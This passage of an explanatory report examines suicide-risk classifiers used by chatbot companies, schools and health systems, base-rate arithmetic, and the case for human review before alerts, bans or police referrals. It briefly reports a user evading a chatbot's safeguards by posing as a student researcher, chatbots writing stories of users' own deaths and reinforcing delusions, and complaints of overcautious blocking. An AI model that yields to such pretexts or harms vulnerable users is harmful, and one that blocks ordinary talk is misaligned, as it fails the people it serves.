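# Human oversight of automated suicide-risk classifiers in decisions about users

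## What suicide-risk classifiers do and what is decided with them

A suicide-risk classifier is a model that takes in text, behaviour or health records and outputs a score or category for suicide risk. Chatbot companies run these models on conversations, and social networks run them on posts. Schools buy monitoring tools that scan what pupils type, and some health systems score their patients' records. The aim is to find people in danger early enough to help them. Many people at risk never reach a clinic. *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) cites a World Health Organization figure of around 800,000 suicides a year.

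In a simpler form of this practice, search engines have answered queries about suicide with a helpline number for more than a decade, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop of AI companies, clinicians and people who have lived through suicidal crises. People confide in chatbots at length and come back to them, so a chatbot company holds much more evidence about each user than a search company does, and it can do much more with that evidence than display a phone number.

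### From a message to a flag

Developers of a classifier for chat messages start with a written guide to what counts as a sign of risk. People, or another model, use the guide to label a large set of example messages. Software splits each message into short pieces and converts them into numbers, which the model combines through many layers of adjustable weights into a single output, commonly between 0 and 1. Training changes the weights until the outputs for the labelled examples are close to the labels. The model can then score unlabelled messages. Some classifiers output a category instead of a number. Llama Guard, a safety model that Meta supplies to developers, sorts text into numbered hazard classes, one of which is suicide and self-harm, and the developer decides whether to block anything.

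A model for health records differs mainly in its inputs and labels. The input is a row of variables for each patient, such as age, diagnoses, prescriptions and earlier attempts, and the label is what later happened to that patient. These datasets can have very many variables but very few outcomes. Fanshawe and Fazel point to a machine-learning study of the general US population that examined 2,978 risk factors in a dataset with 222 suicide events. Under a rule of thumb they give, at least ten events for each factor, that study would have needed nearly 30,000 events.

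A score does nothing until someone sets a threshold, the score above which a given action follows. An output above the threshold is a flag. One score can serve several thresholds: a company might show a helpline at 0.3 and send the conversation to a reviewer at 0.9. Nothing in the data settles where these lines should go, since moving one only exchanges one kind of mistake for another. In OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company behind ChatGPT acknowledged that some content had slipped past its blocks, usually because a classifier had underestimated how severe it was, and that it was tuning the thresholds in response. (That classifier judged content, not the danger a user was in, but the mechanism is the same.)

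A classifier's assessment also depends on how much context it considers. A question about how to write a will is ordinary by itself but more worrying after an hour of talk about being a burden to everyone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system that carries such context forward, even between conversations, in "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes these notes, and the company keeps them for a limited time. An assessment that appears to be about one message may therefore depend on a long history that another model has condensed.

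### Expressed risk and future behaviour

The word "risk" here can refer to what a person expresses now (a wish to be dead, a plan, access to the means) or to what the person will do later, and these two targets are easily confused.

Clinicians grade the severity of expressed risk, often with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard set of questions. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a range from self-harm that relieves emotional pain, with no wish to die, through passive thoughts of death, to active thoughts, planning, intent, preparation and an attempt. People move along this range in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation, so a severity level can go out of date within the hour.

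A second reader can check the same day, against the same text, whether a classifier has graded a message correctly. A forecast of behaviour is much harder to check, because the outcome may not be known for months or years and acting on the forecast in the meantime can change it. If a flagged person gets help and lives, the data will show a false alarm, even if the help prevented a suicide.

The connection between the two targets is also weaker than most people would guess. In most populations the risk of death by suicide is below 1%, and Fanshawe and Fazel note that most patients with suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four in every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. The best predictors are earlier suicide attempts and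 self-injury, but most AI systems have no access to that history. *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, published by Partnership on AI, the nonprofit that convened the workshop, states that any assessment has low predictive power for real-world suicide and self-harm.

What people say can also hide their risk, because they choose whom they tell. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* recounts the death of Sophie Rottenberg in February 2025, at age 29. Her parents, closest friend and therapist did not know she was suicidal, but she had told ChatGPT in an exchange of nearly 1,800 pages. A classifier would have found far more evidence in the chat log than in a clinician's notes. Other people hide their state from the chatbot. Saltz and Leibowicz cite the writer Django Ellenhorn, who described getting past a chatbot's safeguards while actively suicidal by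 claiming to be a student doing research.

The distinction affects what anyone may do with a flag. Someone who writes about a suicide plan has given a good reason to offer help, even if they would never have acted on it. Holding someone in hospital against their will needs a stronger justification, usually a belief about what they would otherwise do. The harshest responses therefore depend on predicting a person's actions, which is what classifiers are least able to do.

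### Why most flags for a rare danger are false

The base rate is the share of the screened population that has the condition or outcome, within a stated time. Sensitivity is the share of people truly at risk whom the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves unflagged. Neither of these answers the question that matters to whoever has a flag on the screen, which is how likely it is that this flagged person is really at risk. That quantity is the positive predictive value, or PPV, the share of flagged people who are truly at risk:

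$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

The numerator is the share of the whole population that the classifier flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share that it flags wrongly.

This example uses invented figures to show how the base rate dominates the results. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, 1,000 of them in acute danger, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

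| | In acute danger | Not in acute danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier finds 900 of the 1,000. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990 people. The PPV is therefore 900 divided by 10,890, or about 8%, so roughly eleven of every twelve flags are false. A flag still raises a person's estimated probability from one in a thousand to about one in twelve, which is ample reason to look more closely but a poor reason to send someone to the person's home.

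Raising the threshold improves the PPV, but the classifier then misses more people in danger. If the operators of this imaginary service raised it until specificity reached 99.9% and sensitivity fell to 60%, they would get 600 true flags and 999 false ones, a PPV of about 38%, and they would miss 400 people in danger instead of 100. The PPV also depends on how common acute danger is in the population. If the original classifier were used in a clinic where 5% of patients are in acute danger, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the PPV would rise to about 83%. An accuracy figure from one setting therefore does not carry over to another.

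Fanshawe and Fazel make the same point with the positive likelihood ratio, the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds, calculated as sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). To lift a 1% risk to 10%, 25% or 50%, a tool needs a ratio of 11, 33 or 99. The imaginary classifier above has a ratio of 90, which is very generous for any forecast of suicide. One review they cite suggested, with some uncertainty, that the best machine-learning methods might perform at the equivalent of an odds ratio of 12. More data would not remove this obstacle. They do think a rise from 1% to between 5% and 10% can help a clinician who reads it alongside a fuller assessment, for instance by prompting a safety plan. They conclude that nobody should use prediction rules in isolation to make clinical decisions or allocate interventions.

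Calibration is a separate property. A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the cases it scores at 10% are positive. A classifier can rank people in the right order and still give them the wrong probabilities. Because real positives are scarce, developers often train on a set in which half the examples are positive. If a model is perfectly calibrated on such a set and is then applied without correction to a population with a base rate of one in a thousand, a reviewer will see a score of 99% for people whose true probability is about 9%.

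The best public figure for how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicide risk comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that around 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. NPR applied that share to the 900 million users ChatGPT cites and got more than 1.35 million people a week. No later figure seems to have replaced OpenAI's estimate. NPR (2026) was still using the same data in September, and Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), which covers the company's first report on teenage use, gives time spent and responses to break reminders but no figure for suicide risk.

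The 0.15% figure measures only explicitly expressed risk, so it leaves out people who hint. It does not estimate how many users will attempt suicide. OpenAI calls it an initial analysis and warns that for events this rare, small differences in method can change the result a great deal. By the same arithmetic, if a detector wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors alone would produce an apparent rate of nearly 0.1%. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that useful recall means tolerating some false positives. It uses the computer science terms "precision" for PPV and "recall" for sensitivity.

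If the illustrative classifier were applied to NPR's numbers, with 1.35 million people to find among 900 million, it would produce about 1.2 million true flags and 9 million false ones every week. OpenAI did not publish its system's sensitivity and specificity in that post, and the real totals may be far lower. But any company of this size that wants a person to look at every flag might have to review millions of them.

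### What a flag can set off

The actions below are listed roughly from mildest to most serious, though a particular person might well fear a call to a parent more than a visit from a stranger.

| Action | What is at stake | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | Welfare, usually slightly | Yes: the user can ignore it |
| Change of model or features | Access to part of the service | Yes, often within the same conversation |
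| Account restriction | Access to the service, and welfare if the user relied on it | Partly: the company can restore the account but not the time without it |
| Notice to a parent or contact | Welfare and privacy | No: the recipient cannot unlearn it |
| Police visit | Welfare and legal rights | No |
| Involuntary psychiatric examination | Liberty and other legal rights, and welfare | No: release ends the stay but does not erase it |

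Crisis banners are already triggered automatically, for example by a classifier in Anthropic's chatbot Claude. If the designers let the conversation continue, a banner takes almost nothing away from the user. The user loses more when a helpline number replaces the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz summarise such a policy for Google's Gemini, under which a prompt flagged as high-probability for self-harm leads to crisis resources and no further reply. In their view, a system that breaks off and displays a number is not necessarily giving adequate support by clinical standards.

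A change of model is less visible. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. When some users objected, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that routing works message by message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Switching models is one of the easiest interventions to reverse, but a user who does not ask may never learn that it happened.

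Restricting an account takes more away from the user. OpenAI's reviewers can ban users, but the company describes that power in connection with people who plan to harm others, not themselves. It is hard to say how a ban would affect a suicidal user. Someone in Rottenberg's position would lose access to the chatbot, and she had confided in no one else. Her mother, however, believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have reached people who could have helped.

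Notifying a parent or a friend is the first step that sends information outside the service. OpenAI alerts the parents of teenagers with linked accounts when a small team of staff sees signs of acute distress. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature, available since May 2026, that lets adults nominate someone to receive similar alerts. OpenAI writes that its parental controls may raise an alarm when there is no real danger, and that it prefers this to staying silent. That may be the right choice for most families, but in a home where the parent is part of the problem, an alert could do lasting damage whether or not the danger is real.

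The public record is unclear on whether AI companies request welfare checks, which are visits by police or other responders to see whether a person is safe. OpenAI stated in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that did so as of early 2026, but their footnote relies on OpenAI's August statement. Three weeks after that statement, OpenAI's chief executive set out a different rule for minors in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025). If a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, the company will try to contact the parents and, if it cannot reach them, will contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. OpenAI also estimates users' ages from how they use the product and treats doubtful cases as minors. The response therefore depends on two classifiers, one for suicide risk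 and one for age, and an error in the age estimate could expose an adult to a response the company meant for minors.

Crisis hotlines sometimes call the police when staff judge the danger imminent. Saltz and Leibowicz report that this "active rescue" is fraught, especially for minority groups at higher risk of violence from officers. It can end in an involuntary psychiatric examination, where clinicians hold a person for assessment without consent. Chatbot companies do not order these examinations, so a flag leads to one only through other people, such as a parent who calls an emergency number or an officer who decides to take someone to hospital. Each of them may treat the alert as better evidence than it is. Whoever sets the threshold for a notice therefore also indirectly sets how often the later steps occur.

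The severe steps also affect the classifier's inputs. Some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary hold, and many hide suicidal thoughts from professionals for the same reason. If users came to believe that a chatbot might send the police, some would presumably stop writing about suicide, and the system would miss people it is meant to identify.

### The question and three answers to it

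A consequential decision is one that materially affects a person's welfare, access to a service or legal rights. An involuntary examination plainly qualifies and an ordinary banner hardly does, but most of the disagreement is about the steps in between. A classifier's output is the sole basis for an action when no other evidence is used and no person can change the result. Human review here means that a person with the authority and information to reject the flag examines the case before any action is taken. The question is which of the six actions may be taken on a classifier's output alone.

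One view holds that a person must confirm every serious decision before the system acts on it. Defenders of automatic action reply that a system should be able to act without a reviewer when the step is mild or delay is dangerous, because review takes time and reviewers also make mistakes. A third view holds that if the scores predict suicide poorly, neither a machine nor a person should use them to ration help or impose force, and what people receive should depend on what they need.

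## The case for requiring a person to confirm each serious action

Supporters of human confirmation hold that a trained person must examine each case, and be free to reject it, before anyone alerts a user's friend, closes the account or sends police to the user's home. They accept the use of classifiers to find cases, since no team could read everything a chatbot's users type and a model can at least pick out the conversations worth reviewing. They object to letting the model decide what happens next.

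Several companies have built some version of this requirement into their products. GoGuardian, whose Beacon software scans what pupils do on school devices, tells schools that its alerts are "signals that require human judgment" and do not confirm that a student is in immediate danger. OpenAI promises that a person reviews every Trusted Contact notification before it is sent, and Facebook's older programme for detecting suicidal posts also had reviewers check what the model flagged before emergency services were contacted. No supporter of the requirement asks for a person to approve showing a user a helpline number.

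### What the reviewer is supposed to add

The usual argument for requiring confirmation is that a person can judge a message in context. "I can't do this any more" might come from a suicidal person, a novelist, or someone drafting a resignation letter. A classifier may not be able to distinguish these cases, but a reviewer can read the whole conversation and work out which it is. This argument was easier to make when software scored one message at a time. OpenAI's systems now carry forward notes about earlier conversations, so a reviewer who reads only the transcript may have no more evidence than the model had.

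The most important context is often outside the text, such as whether the user is alone tonight or told a therapist the same thing yesterday, and someone has to ask to learn it. A school counsellor can find the pupil and ask. OpenAI says its reviewers read and decide, and mentions no power to contact the user, so in Trusted Contact much of the missing context emerges only after the notice is sent, when the friend calls.

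A second reading of the same text can still help if the reader makes different mistakes from the model. In the earlier example of an imaginary service with a million users, the classifier produced 900 true flags and 9,990 false ones. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the true flags and rejected 90% of the false ones, they would pass 810 true flags and 999 false ones, and the PPV would rise from about 8% to about 45%. They would also reject the flags for 90 people in acute danger and, if they saw only flagged cases, could not find the 100 whom the classifier missed. These reviewer rates are also invented, and the gain will be much smaller if the reviewers and the model misread the same ambiguous sentences.

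Defenders of review also want somebody to answer for an error. If a friend gets an alarming message about a danger that never existed, the user can reasonably ask who decided to send it and why. Human therapists are the natural comparison, though people often overstate it. LAist, a Los Angeles newsroom, reported that the law does not universally require therapists to report self-harm, but that they must intervene if the client is at immediate risk. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* was less careful, describing a therapist as mandated to report a client who is a danger to herself. LAist's account suits the argument better because it leaves a judgement to a particular clinician whom the client knows and can hold to account.

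At a chatbot company, by contrast, the user does not know who the reviewer is, and the company would be responsible for a wrong alert whether or not an employee had approved it. Review adds accountability only if the reviewer has the authority to refuse and leaves a record that others can examine later. GoGuardian, for example, logs which staff received an alert, when they acknowledged it and what they did.

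Another argument is that people should have a chance to respond before others make a serious decision about them. A flagged user might explain that the text is from a play, or that her sister is already on the way over, and a reviewer can weigh that reply. But requiring review does not guarantee her this chance, since a reviewer can approve an alert without contacting her.

Finally, requiring human confirmation might build trust. People like Sophie Rottenberg, who confided only in ChatGPT, might be less afraid to speak if they were promised that a person would review any alert before it was sent. This is a guess about behaviour, and the promise could instead discourage users who dislike the idea of a human reviewer more than the risk of a mistake.

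### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026 for adults with personal accounts. In the settings, the user enters one person's name and email address and ticks a consent box. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* advises users to talk with that person first and suggests wording. The nominee then has a week to accept, and the feature does nothing until they do. According to OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact*, the nominee agrees to check in, listen and help the user find more support, but does not become responsible for keeping the user safe.

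Once the feature is active, automated systems look for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern. When they find it, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and offers opening lines in case the user would rather get in touch first. The case then goes to what OpenAI calls a small team of specially trained people, who aim to finish their review in under an hour. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if the user receives no warning, the conversation does not go to human review and the contact receives no notification.

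The reviewers apply a fairly low standard: whether the conversation "may indicate" a serious safety concern. They judge what the user has expressed and don't forecast what the user will do. If they confirm the concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. OpenAI's sample message names the user, gives suicide as the general reason and encourages the contact to reach out. It contains no details from the chat and includes a caution that the system may have misread the conversation.

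The warning is similar to notice of a hearing, but OpenAI describes no way for the user to reply to the reviewers. The user can remove the contact at any time, but OpenAI does not explain whether removing the contact after the warning would stop a notification already under review.

The main steps of Trusted Contact have not changed since May. OpenAI's launch post referred to self-harm, but the current help pages refer to suicide. If OpenAI narrowed the detection along with the wording, the feature no longer covers people who injure themselves without wishing to die, but the company does not address this. In September, NPR reported that the feature did not work in voice conversations and that new users were not hearing about it. When a producer asked ChatGPT about Trusted Contact, it at first suggested that she was thinking of another app.

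Outsiders cannot judge how well the review works. OpenAI's launch post and help pages don't include error rates, the number of alerts or how often the team meets its one-hour target, and they describe the reviewers' qualifications only with the word "trained". When NPR asked about uptake, a spokesperson reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. The most useful missing figure may be the share of flags that reviewers reject. If it were close to zero, either the classifier would be remarkably good or the reviewers would be approving whatever they received. Independent clinicians could check a sample of cases to find out which.

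OpenAI has been somewhat more open about its referrals to the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) quotes the company's count of more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI gave the count in a post about violence and didn't break it down, so readers can't tell whether any of the cases concerned suicide. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. Figures on Trusted Contact would fit in that report.

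### The earlier alerts to parents

Trusted Contact grew out of a system for teenagers that OpenAI announced in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). The two systems look alike to the reviewer but differ considerably in what the user has agreed to, as the current rules in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* show.

| | Trusted Contact | Alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the alert | One adult whom the user picks | The parent or guardian whose account is linked |
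| How it starts | The user nominates, the contact accepts | Either side invites, the other accepts; alerts are then on by default |
| Subject | Suicide | Self-harm, disordered eating, and some action taken over violence |
| Human review first | Always | For self-harm and disordered eating; violence may follow another process |
| Warning to the user before review | Yes | None described |
| Chat transcript included | No | No |
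| Leaving | The user can remove the contact, who receives a notice | Either side can unlink; the parent receives a notice if the teenager does |

A teenager who accepts a link to a parent's account agrees to both alerts and parental control over settings such as quiet hours, and a 14-year-old may not feel free to refuse. The teenager can unlink later, but the parent will see it. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* notes that teenagers with no linked parent still get the restricted version of the product, but without parental notifications.

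OpenAI has since extended the alerts to cases in which it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to an update of 13 July 2026 in the Korean edition of the announcement, *자녀 보호 기능 소개* (2025). The company is also introducing notices to parents when ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends an account over a serious concern about violence. OpenAI commits to specially trained reviewers for self-harm and disordered eating but does not specify the process for violence. So even a company that promises human review of suicide alerts requires a person to confirm first only for particular kinds of alert.

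### What consent does and what review does

Human review makes Trusted Contact's notices more accurate, but OpenAI's right to send them comes mostly from the user's consent. If OpenAI dropped the reviewers but kept the opt-in, an adult who understood that most alerts would be false could still sensibly ask for her sister to hear about every flag. An error would mean an unnecessary phone call from someone she had chosen. If OpenAI kept the reviewers but dropped the opt-in, a careful reviewer might read a man's chat, conclude correctly that he was in danger and write to his brother. Many people would feel wronged by that even though nobody had made a mistake, and the company could defend itself only by arguing that it was an emergency.

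Asking for the user's consent also provides information that a reviewer lacks. A transcript may not show that a user's father would respond with rage and their aunt with kindness, but the user knows this and can nominate the aunt. The worst danger of a notice is that it reaches the wrong person, and letting the user choose the recipient guards against this better than careful reading of the transcript would.

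Trusted Contact is weaker evidence for compulsory review than it first appears, because an automatic version could also be acceptable if users knowingly chose it. The current product still needs its reviewers, since its users have agreed only to a notice sent after human review.

The timing of consent also matters, because a choice made before a crisis is more likely to reflect what the person wants. In an interview in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside compared suicidal thinking to tunnel vision. She said people in that state struggle to recall hope or past resilience and may make permanent decisions they would never otherwise make. Whiteside later told NPR that focus group participants who had survived attempts or were living with suicidal thoughts wanted to pick a contact in advance, "while they were thinking clearly".

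OpenAI only partly follows this logic. ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone already in distress, which Whiteside's account implies is the wrong time. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer it to all users before any emergency. Users can also remove the contact at any time, so someone in crisis can undo a decision they made when calm. That may be the right rule for an optional feature, and the contact does learn of the removal, so an attentive friend might ask about it.

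The larger weakness is that consent covers few people and few actions. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others, and that those who have never confided in anyone may be reluctant to sign up. Someone as secretive as Rottenberg might well have nominated nobody. Users who agree to a message also haven't agreed to everything the recipient may do with it. OpenAI advises contacts to call the emergency services if they believe the user is in immediate danger, so even a notice that contains no details can lead to a police visit.

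There is rarely an earlier agreement to rely on for an account ban, a police visit or an involuntary examination. The arguments for having a person decide, and for giving that person more information than a transcript, are much stronger for these actions.

### Delay, cost and strangers reading the chat

Review takes time, and a suicidal crisis can be short. Whiteside told Frances that people in one are unlikely to feel as strongly a few days or even a few hours later, so an hour's wait could take up much of the dangerous period. Defenders of review reply that ChatGPT immediately offers crisis lines and encourages the user to contact a friend, and only the message to a third party waits for a reviewer. They can also point out that OpenAI tells users not to treat Trusted Contact as an emergency service. This is a fair answer as long as the immediate help works and review takes no more than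 an hour.

Tests give reason to doubt ChatGPT's parental alerts. Testers for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) discussed suicide, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. No alert came within an hour, Raj reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. In wider testing over several weeks, the parents' accounts received four alerts, some of them hours or days after the first crisis-level message.

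OpenAI answered that alerts become active only about three hours after the accounts are linked, and that most of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that notices came only to accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations behind them, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day as worries over risks grow* (2026). A three-hour wait would explain silence on a new account but not an alert that arrived days late. (The testers' institute takes part of its funding from industry, including the OpenAI Foundation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026).)

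Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the classifier never flagged the conversations or reviewers saw them and decided against an alert, so none of this shows that the reviewers were slow. If the classifier never flagged the conversations, faster reviewers would not have helped.

Cost is a harder objection. At ChatGPT's size, the same illustrative classifier would produce about 10 million flags a week. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 42,000 reviewers working 40 hours a week, whereas a team of fifty could read about 12,000. A company with a small team must therefore raise the threshold or limit who is eligible, as an opt-in feature does sharply. Defenders can reply that a company should not take a serious step on a case it cannot afford to review. That protects people from wrongful interventions, but it does not help a person in danger whose conversation scores just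 below the threshold.

Human review also intrudes on privacy, and some users will mind a stranger reading their most private messages more than they would mind a false alarm. Defenders of human review have a decent reply in the case of Trusted Contact, because users opt in, are warned before anyone reads the chat, and know that the transcript won't be sent to their friend. The reply is weaker for teenagers, because OpenAI describes no such warning for them.

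When no outside reviewer checks a school monitoring alert first, staff learn about a false flag before anyone has ruled it out. A Beacon alert gives the staff on a school's list the pupil's identity, screenshots and recent browsing history, and a school can set it to text the counsellor and the principal at once. These people know the pupil and can go and talk to them, which is an advantage over a distant reviewer. But if the flag is false, a stranger who reads and discards it may well intrude less on the pupil than a principal who will remember it.

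## The case for letting the system act without a reviewer

The modest case for automatic action is that the system should immediately offer users help that takes few resources and can be reversed, because a false alarm does them almost no harm. The strong case is that even a serious step, such as calling the police, should not wait for a reviewer in an emergency.

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, openly supports the modest version. Its help page for users, *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, explains: "We'd rather offer support when it's not needed than miss an opportunity to help". It is harder to find a supporter of the strong version. Sam Altman came closest in September 2025, when he spoke of calling the authorities about suicidal minors, but he did not say that the call would skip human review. The argument from delay still leads towards the strong version, so that version needs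 an answer whether or not anyone has endorsed it.

### Claude's crisis banner

A small AI model, separate from Claude, scans active conversations on Claude.ai. Anthropic explains in a post about users' wellbeing that this classifier looks for moments when "further resources could be beneficial", which is a much wider target than suicidal intent. It flags possible suicidal thoughts and fiction about suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's written protocol for these cases also covers people who ask how to help someone else in distress.

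After a flag, a banner appears with ways to chat with a trained person, call a helpline or find resources in the user's country. ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of verified helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the list. A user in the United States sees the 988 Lifeline and a user in Britain sees the Samaritans. The banner may also offer a safety plan, a short guide to the user's own warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. The nonprofit Koko provides the plan free and without an account, and it takes about five minutes to fill in.

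If the user dismisses the banner, it does not reappear for about two hours. Anthropic sends nothing from the conversation to the helplines or to Koko, and using or ignoring the resources does not affect the user's account. The company describes no human step between the flag and the banner.

Flagging fiction about suicide is justified because some users ask for a story about their own death. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations across 77 model variants and found that current chatbots almost never encourage suicide explicitly but often comply with requests for such stories, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*. A reviewer would often have only the same text as the classifier to tell these users from novelists. Showing a helpline banner to both groups makes it unnecessary to tell them apart, and a novelist can close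 the banner and keep writing.

Anthropic does not let automated systems take more serious steps without review. If a user mentions being under 18, a classifier flags the account for review, and Anthropic disables the account only after confirming that it belongs to a minor. When a worried friend or another outside party reports a user, staff follow a separate procedure and assess how specific and imminent the danger is.

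ChatGPT has a similar feature, a small message such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in". According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, the message can appear in response to what the user types or to pages the user opens in Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Someone who is only reading a news report about a suicide could presumably set it off, but that false alarm would do little harm.

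### Switching the model in mid-conversation

A banner leaves the conversation as it was. Automatic switching changes what the user is talking to, and it has caused far more anger.

In early September 2025, OpenAI said it would switch conversations to a reasoning model when it detected a sign of acute distress, whichever model the user had picked. By the end of the month, Nick Turley was describing a system for "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder pointed out was a broader category. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, from 3 October the router sent these messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, because an update had made it as good at handling them as the reasoning model.

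In December OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers on its cheap Go plan to reasoning models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented this as the end of reasoning models for those users' sensitive questions, although according to OpenAI, GPT-5 Instant had been handling such questions since October. The release notes up to August 2026 list no later change to how sensitive chats are routed.

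Some of the objections were about control. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn the switching off and could not easily tell when it happened. One complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". Having an employee approve each switch would not have addressed these objections. A visible label and a way to turn the switching off would have addressed most of them, but would also have let people in danger opt out.

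Other objections concerned users' welfare. Many users had found the older model GPT-4o warm and consistent, and its successor cold. The Decoder reported that neurodivergent users and people under stress, who had used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts, were running into more blocked content and cautious reactions to neutral remarks. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5 and 5 instant guardrails, censorships and re-routings*, one person wrote that the AI had twice saved their life. They said they could no longer confide in it without being switched to a model that gave them helpline numbers. They had already tried those helplines and found the staff "cold and nasty".

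A single anonymous post cannot show how common this is, but it does reveal a gap in the modest argument, which covers only the harm from false alarms. This person had a history of suicide attempts, so a flag on their messages may well have been correct. In that case, any harm came from the response to the flag, and a more accurate classifier would not have prevented it.

There is a fair amount to say for the switch even so. In Transluce's simulations, earlier models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions in up to 82% of chats, Digital Trends reports. Some of the people who most missed GPT-4o may have been the ones with most to gain from leaving it. (OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, so that particular choice no longer exists.)

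OpenAI's "safety summaries", notes about earlier signs of danger that its systems carry between conversations, are a less visible intervention of the same kind. In the company's internal tests, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% across separate conversations. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates with these figures, so they don't show how often responses were safe before or after the improvement. Evaluators rated the summaries 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Some notes may therefore be wrong, and a wrong note could make ChatGPT respond more cautiously to a user who has no idea why.

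### Help that no stranger has to read

Automatic help is also more private, because a banner can appear without any employee reading the chat. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she had told no person, and someone like her might stop writing if she thought an employee would read it. People do notice whether staff read chats. After OpenAI described its review process in August 2025, heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* treated the news that staff read flagged chats as a revelation, even though the passage it quoted covered only users who planned to harm others.

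Removing the reviewer protects privacy only partly, because software still scans everyone's conversations to find a few, and somebody has to look at real examples now and then to learn whether the system works. Developers could limit this intrusion by using conversations that users chose to send them. Anthropic did this when it tested whether Claude could recover in a conversation that had already gone wrong, using chats that people had submitted through the feedback button.

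The privacy argument also fails when the system contacts someone outside the conversation. An automatic message to a parent or the police would spare the user review by a stranger, but it would disclose her state to people who know her name or can come to her door. Privacy is therefore a reason for the modest version and against the strong one.

### Does the help arrive?

A false alarm may do little harm, but automatic help is useful only if it appears when someone needs it. Most of the recent evidence is about chatbots' own replies, which companies also rely on, without a reviewer, to direct people to human help.

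In testing, chatbots responded very well to a first mention of suicide. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Each conversation opened with one of 15 statements adapted from the Columbia scale, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act that day. The chatbots referred the user to outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. Nearly all of the first referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line.

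Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, set a harder test. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, some with only indirect signs of distress. Each conversation came with a list of things that a good reply should do, which an AI model drafted from the clinicians' notes and the clinicians then largely rewrote. Three AI judges decided by majority whether a reply met each criterion, and its score was the share of the total weight it earned:

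$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i \ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

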